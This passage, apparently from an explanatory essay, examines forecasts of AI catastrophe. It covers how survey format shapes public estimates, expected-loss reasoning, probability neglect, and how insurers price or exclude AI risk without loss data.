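Much of the difference between the Delphi survey and the others comes from their definitions, since a $100 billion loss is far smaller than 800 million deaths. But definitions can't easily explain all of it. The medians from the institute's 2026 panel imply only about a 16% chance by 2031 of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Any Delphi catastrophe with a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would meet that threshold, yet the Delphi experts gave one of their 24 risks alone a 21.5% chance. Either they were thinking mostly of other harms, such as the collapse of democracy, or a few high answers pulled up the average, or the two panels disagree.

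*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views during the tournament's four months of argument, although participants had a financial incentive to be persuasive. Forecasters who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This suggests that the disagreement is partly about how dangerous the world is in general, not just about AI.

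Who took part and who stayed may also have affected the forecasts. In comments on that announcement, readers of the full report noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They added that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A smaller project with 22 people shows how much forecasts depend on who takes part. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, experts chosen for their concern about AI gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

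The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the experts and superforecasters on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were equally accurate overall, so the comparison doesn't show whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is nearer the truth. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, which is a mild reason for anyone who thought AI was dangerous only if it advanced quickly to raise their estimate of the risk.

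#### One question, two formats

The general public's estimates can depend more on how the question is asked than on what people believe about AI. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median probability of 2% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample example probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

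The follow-up introduced the 1-in-X format and the examples together, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) cites research in which people found a risk of "1 in 20" more worrying than one of 5%. People may react to a number they read differently from how they choose one, but this finding gives no reason to think that the format alone would make their answers so low. The examples are probably a large part of the reason, because several were extremely unlikely events and people may have picked a number in the same range. Percentages can push answers up, since 1% feels very small and few people think of writing 0.000003%.

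An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the format would matter less for experts, who mostly had a view beforehand, and for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the format changed the public's answers by a factor of 600,000, so even a much smaller effect on experts could be large. Until somebody repeats the test with experts, a forecaster should prefer surveys that ask in both formats and should give the public's figures no weight as evidence about the risk itself. The figures are still evidence about the public, who evidently have no settled number in mind.

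### When does a rare risk deserve heavy attention?

The usual starting point is to multiply how often a harm happens by how bad it is. The table shows this calculation for two invented risks, using two possible probabilities for the rare one.

| | Frequency | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday AI fraud | 1,000 cases a year | $100,000 | $100 million |
| AI-caused financial collapse, higher estimate | 1 in 1,000 a year | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
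| AI-caused financial collapse, lower estimate | 1 in 100,000 a year | $1 trillion | $10 million |

With the higher estimate, the collapse deserves ten times as much attention as the fraud, although it has never happened and probably won't for centuries; with the lower estimate, it deserves a tenth as much. The attention ratio can't help choose between the estimates, because it is undefined for a harm with no occurrences. The incident record can't help either, because it would take about 3,000 years without a collapse to rule out even the higher estimate. People who disagree about whether the press should cover the collapse more or less can therefore both be reasoning correctly from different probabilities.

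A very low probability also needs checking before anyone uses it to dismiss a risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of the disaster if it does. The overall chance is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times higher than the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Ord and colleagues used the safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. The problem is worse for AI because there is no established theory from which to calculate a tiny probability. The same doubt applies to arguments that disaster is almost certain.

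#### The case against: probability neglect

Cass Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) describes how people who are frightened enough barely consider how likely something is. Availability is a different error, which leads people to misjudge the likelihood. Sunstein's evidence included an experiment in which Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid losing $20 or getting a painful electric shock. For the $20 loss, the typical answer was $1 if the chance was 1% and $18 if it was 99%. For the shock, the typical answers were $7 and $10, so people would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely.

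If people react to human extinction as they did to the shock, a headline reporting a 3% chance of it will frighten them about as much as one reporting 0.38%. Public pressure would then be nearly the same whichever group of forecasters was right, and governments could spend far too much on remote dangers. This is a good reason not to use the intensity of public concern as a measure of risk. But it doesn't show that the public is too concerned, because people who neglect probability also react too weakly when a frightening event becomes much more likely.

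#### The case for: warning and prevention

Attention to a risk can do some good before there are any harms to count. The engineer's memo about Davis-Besse was a response to an event with no victims, and too few people read it. An AI researcher who draws attention to a harmless failure may be doing the same thing as that engineer. The case for such attention is strongest when the warning identifies a particular fault that somebody could fix. "This valve sticks open and the gauge won't show it" is much more useful to an operator than "AI could kill us all".

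Attention to a possible disaster can also prevent it. Juliette Kayyem, a homeland security specialist, said in a discussion reported by the Harvard Kennedy School that officials should judge their success by the harm they avoid. Some of the institute's 2026 forecasters thought that smaller AI disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed 10% of the population. If they are right, a catastrophe will have been avoided partly because people worried about it, and it would be a mistake to cite its absence later as proof that the worry was unnecessary.

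After a false alarm, anyone can claim that precautions prevented a disaster. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been exaggerated. Countries that had done far less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. But those countries may have benefited from software that others had repaired.

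Forecasters can make such disputes easier to settle by giving two probabilities in advance, one if nobody acts and one if people take specified measures. Experts in the Delphi survey put the chance of a catastrophe from competition between AI developers at 16.6% without new measures and 7% with them. But the survey described the measures only as "pragmatic and cost-effective", so in 2030 nobody will be able to say for certain which forecast applied.

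### How do insurers act without loss data?

Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so their behaviour is a useful check on what people say in surveys. They normally set prices from past losses, but there are no past losses from an AI catastrophe.

Most insurers have so far not responded specifically to the risk from AI agents. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most of this risk falls under ordinary policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes and general liability, which neither mention AI nor charge for it. The industry calls this silent coverage. It has grown quickly because business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. Insurers may also overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed it adequately, but in another,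 only one business in five reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, after covering the risk without ever charging for it. American insurers did something similar with terrorism, which they generally included in commercial policies at no extra cost before September 2001. After the attacks they withdrew the cover, which according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* froze construction projects and grounded aircraft until the government stepped in. The paper, from an AI insurance company, warns that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if insurers reacted the same way.

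An insurer may exclude AI risks because it could not pay the largest claims, so an exclusion doesn't mean that it expects a disaster. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a single AI failure that would produce $100 billion in claims. The expected cost is $100 million a year, which customers could easily pay between them. But the insurer would need to find $100 billion at short notice, and few could. An insurer that couldn't would have to refuse the business even if it put the chance at 1 in 10,000.

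Insurers can sometimes cover a risk that has not yet caused any losses. They already cover hurricanes larger than any in their records by simulating thousands of storms and adding up the damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that they develop similar scenarios for AI, track how many customers depend on the same model, and exclude failures of the underlying models from coverage until they can estimate the combined loss. For the worst cases, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or a collapse of critical infrastructure, it proposes sharing the cost more widely. AI developers could jointly own an insurer, investors could buy bonds that lose their value if a catastrophe occurs, and governments could pay for losses above a certain amount.

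If investors did buy such bonds, the interest they demanded would give forecasters a new kind of estimate, from people with money at stake. This estimate would be higher than the true probability, because investors want extra interest for bearing a risk that could ruin them. It would also cover only losses that somebody can be paid for afterwards, which excludes human extinction.
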